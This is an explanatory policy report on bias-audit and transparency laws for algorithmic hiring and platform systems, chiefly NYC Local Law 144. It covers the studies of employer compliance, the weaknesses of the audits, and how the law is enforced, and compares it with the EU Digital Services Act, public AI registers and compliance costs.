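New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates "automated employment decision tools". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises its three main duties. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

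The auditor reports impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it may be breaking discrimination law.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median instead of how many the tool selected. This can hide a difference in who is shortlisted. Suppose 130 men and 130 women apply for the bookkeeping job and 65 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the recruiter reads applications from only 24 men and 6 women, the ratio for the shortlist is 0.25.

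The city's rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may even leave out certain periods of past data if the report discloses this.

### Counting the audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied how many employers had published the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. The emails turned up two more audits.

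| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The students found the search frustrating. Employers put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs or downloadable files, among diversity statements and financial audits with similar names. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the same study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

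Nobody knows how many of these employers the law covered, so the compliance rate is unknown. If all 267 employers with New York jobs used covered tools, the rate was about 5%. If only 50 did, it was 28%, and if only the 14 that published audits did, it was 100%. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The paper lists seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent the notice by email, put the documents somewhere hard to find, or paid for an audit and kept the result secret. Some of these employers broke the law and others didn't, but their websites don't show which.

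The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about warehouses or restaurants. The sample also included employers already known to have published audits, which probably raised the 5%. The count of notices is too low, because the students didn't submit applications and couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

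### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The city's definition gives employers much of this discretion. A tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore buy the same CV tool and have different duties. One that rejects everyone below 30th place on the score alone would be covered. Another could publish nothing and maintain that its recruiters weigh the score equally with experience and references.

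*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, confirms the reading that the law doesn't apply as long as human managers play the predominant role. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One other company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. This may be a real effect of the law, but a count of published audits would not include it.

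An employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to record why or tell the city. The EU AI Act makes providers register systems they consider exempt, so researchers will be able to count those claims, but they still won't find providers that ignore the law altogether.

Employers also have a legal reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 may give a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence. An employer that publishes nothing risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and only if the city notices. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in published reports. They consider it unlikely that nearly all the tools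 produced so little disparity, although they can't prove that employers withheld the bad results.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's nine in 386, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, the rate in the earlier study, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. None of the low ratios in the newer study came from a comparison by sex alone.

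Missing data make many ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change the result. If s people in a group were selected out of n, and x applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate r lies in the range

s / (n + x) ≤ r ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

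The lower limit is the rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper limit is the rate if they all belonged to it and succeeded. Suppose the CV tool shortlisted 192 of 800 women and 300 of 1,000 men, so that the ratio of their rates was 0.80. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The rate for women could be as low as 19.2% (192 / 1,000) or as high as 39.2% (392 / 1,000). If the rate for men stayed at 30%, the ratio would be between 0.64 and 1.31.

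By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. With a range this wide, an employer can't assume that a published ratio of 0.85 is above 0.8 when much of the data is missing.

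Some audits had hardly any connection to real hiring. The law allows test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which is almost certain to give similar results for every group. Employers may also pool data from other companies that use the same tool, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report.

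Employers also complied poorly with the yearly duty. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without a version number for the tool, readers couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios came from a new model or from different applicants. The researchers recommend that the city collect all audits in a public repository, with an identifier and version number for each tool.

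### What the city's enforcers found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

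The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. The department has not confirmed these violations, and one company may account for several. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review couldn't find employers that broke the law by publishing nothing.

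The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because complaints go missing and inspectors look only at employers that have published. The department agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of hiring tools. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

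Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement. Their account of the city's reply is still more informative than a general promise to improve, because it lists what the city refused to do.

The city's policy may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. If the department follows up, researchers could learn how many of the silent employers owed an audit.

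### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires about two dozen platforms and search engines, including YouTube, TikTok and X, to pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. The European Commission publicly names the companies that must be audited. These companies must give the auditor access to data, premises and staff, respond to each recommendation within a month, and publish the report.

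The first audit reports appeared in late November 2024. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Under the Commission's audit rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty can get the same overall opinion as one that fails most of its duties. The individual conclusions are therefore more useful than the overall opinion. Auditors reached negative conclusions on some duties at several of the largest platforms, and some declined to reach a conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating.

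The audit rules let auditors run experiments on a platform's algorithms, but their reports rely heavily on methods from financial auditing, such as interviewing staff, reading internal documents and checking whether a control worked in a sample of cases. These methods suit some duties, such as the duty to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling users, because an auditor can check whether the option exists and works. It is much harder to establish that a platform's measures against risks such as harm to minors are "effective", since the Act doesn't specify how much harm may remain.

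Before the reports appeared, Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms could reduce algorithm auditing to a standard routine. Their concern seems justified, although a routine check of controls is still useful if readers don't mistake it for a test of the algorithm. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, published the same year, Daphne Keller made the related criticism that standardised compliance can push platforms towards whatever is easiest to count and document.

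In December 2025 the Commission issued the Act's first fine for non-compliance, €120 million against X, based on its own two-year investigation. The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Audits can give the Commission leads, but this case suggests that a regulator still needs staff who can investigate independently.

### Public-sector registers

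Governments have been slow to publish records of their own systems. The United Kingdom made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. A record describes what a tool does, which data it uses and how staff oversee it. In late November that year, The Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since the duty began. By January 2025, the register held 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Public attention after the press report may have contributed to the increase, though departments may already have been preparing the records.

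Such a number is hard to interpret, as Canada's example shows. In November 2025 the federal government launched a register listing more than 400 AI systems across 42 institutions, while departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments. Most of this gap may not reflect breaches, since the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions, and many listed systems do other work or were still experiments. The register does give outsiders a list of systems to ask about.

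New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools under a different law, Local Law 35. According to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026), the city's technology office told Route Fifty that the March 2026 report contained a record number of tools. This may mean that agencies use more AI, that they report more of it, or both. But the state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own systems, and the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (McDonough, 2026).

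### What the duties cost

Businesses argue that lawmakers impose these duties without knowing the cost. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, made this case for the US Chamber of Commerce at Colorado's October hearing. The state had published no cost estimate for its rules, and the final rules were due only shortly before they took effect. The attorney general had said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but that promise doesn't bind him later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or staged dates and a chance to correct mistakes before being penalized.

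Three privacy and consumer groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, instead urged Colorado to make the rules stronger. The Chamber's request for a cost estimate is reasonable, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties because of the same problem with late rules that the Chamber raised. The lateness of rules is a better argument for publishing them early than for weakening them.

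Some duties also cost much more than others. Storing three years of detailed logs costs an employer almost nothing, but human review costs more. If an employer rejects 19,000 applicants a year, 1% of them ask for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take about 48 hours a year. If everyone asked, they would take 4,750 hours, which is more than two full-time recruiters could do. Colorado's experience after January should show which of these figures is more realistic.

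The European Commission's upper estimate of the cost is €40,400 per high-risk system. For a vendor with one customer that receives 20,000 applications, this is about €2 per application in the first year. With ten such customers, it is about 20 cents. Small vendors with few customers therefore have the strongest complaint about cost, and simplified forms or shared tests would help them more than a general delay.

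Employers may worry more about being sued over the result of an audit than about paying for one. Connecticut's approach partly addresses this by letting employers use their bias tests in their own defence. New York City's law requires employers to publish audit results but offers no similar defence.

### Which designs seem to work better

Visible compliance is best under laws like the Digital Services Act, where an authority names the organisations that owe the duty and knows where to find their reports, and worst under laws like New York City's, where organisations decide for themselves whether they are covered and publish on their own websites. In Britain, a mandatory duty without penalties produced few records until somebody outside government counted them.

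This comparison is weak evidence that the designs caused the differences. The Digital Services Act applies to a small number of very rich companies that face fines of up to 6% of turnover, while Local Law 144 applies to employers of every size and carries much smaller penalties. Large companies also have compliance departments and are used to audits. The comparison measures whether organisations published a report, which a company can do even if its tool discriminates.

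New York City could test the effect of the law's design more directly, without changing the penalties, by requiring every employer that uses a hiring tool to file either an audit or a short statement of why it is exempt. Researchers would then know how many employers claim to be exempt, and the city could inspect a random sample of the claims.
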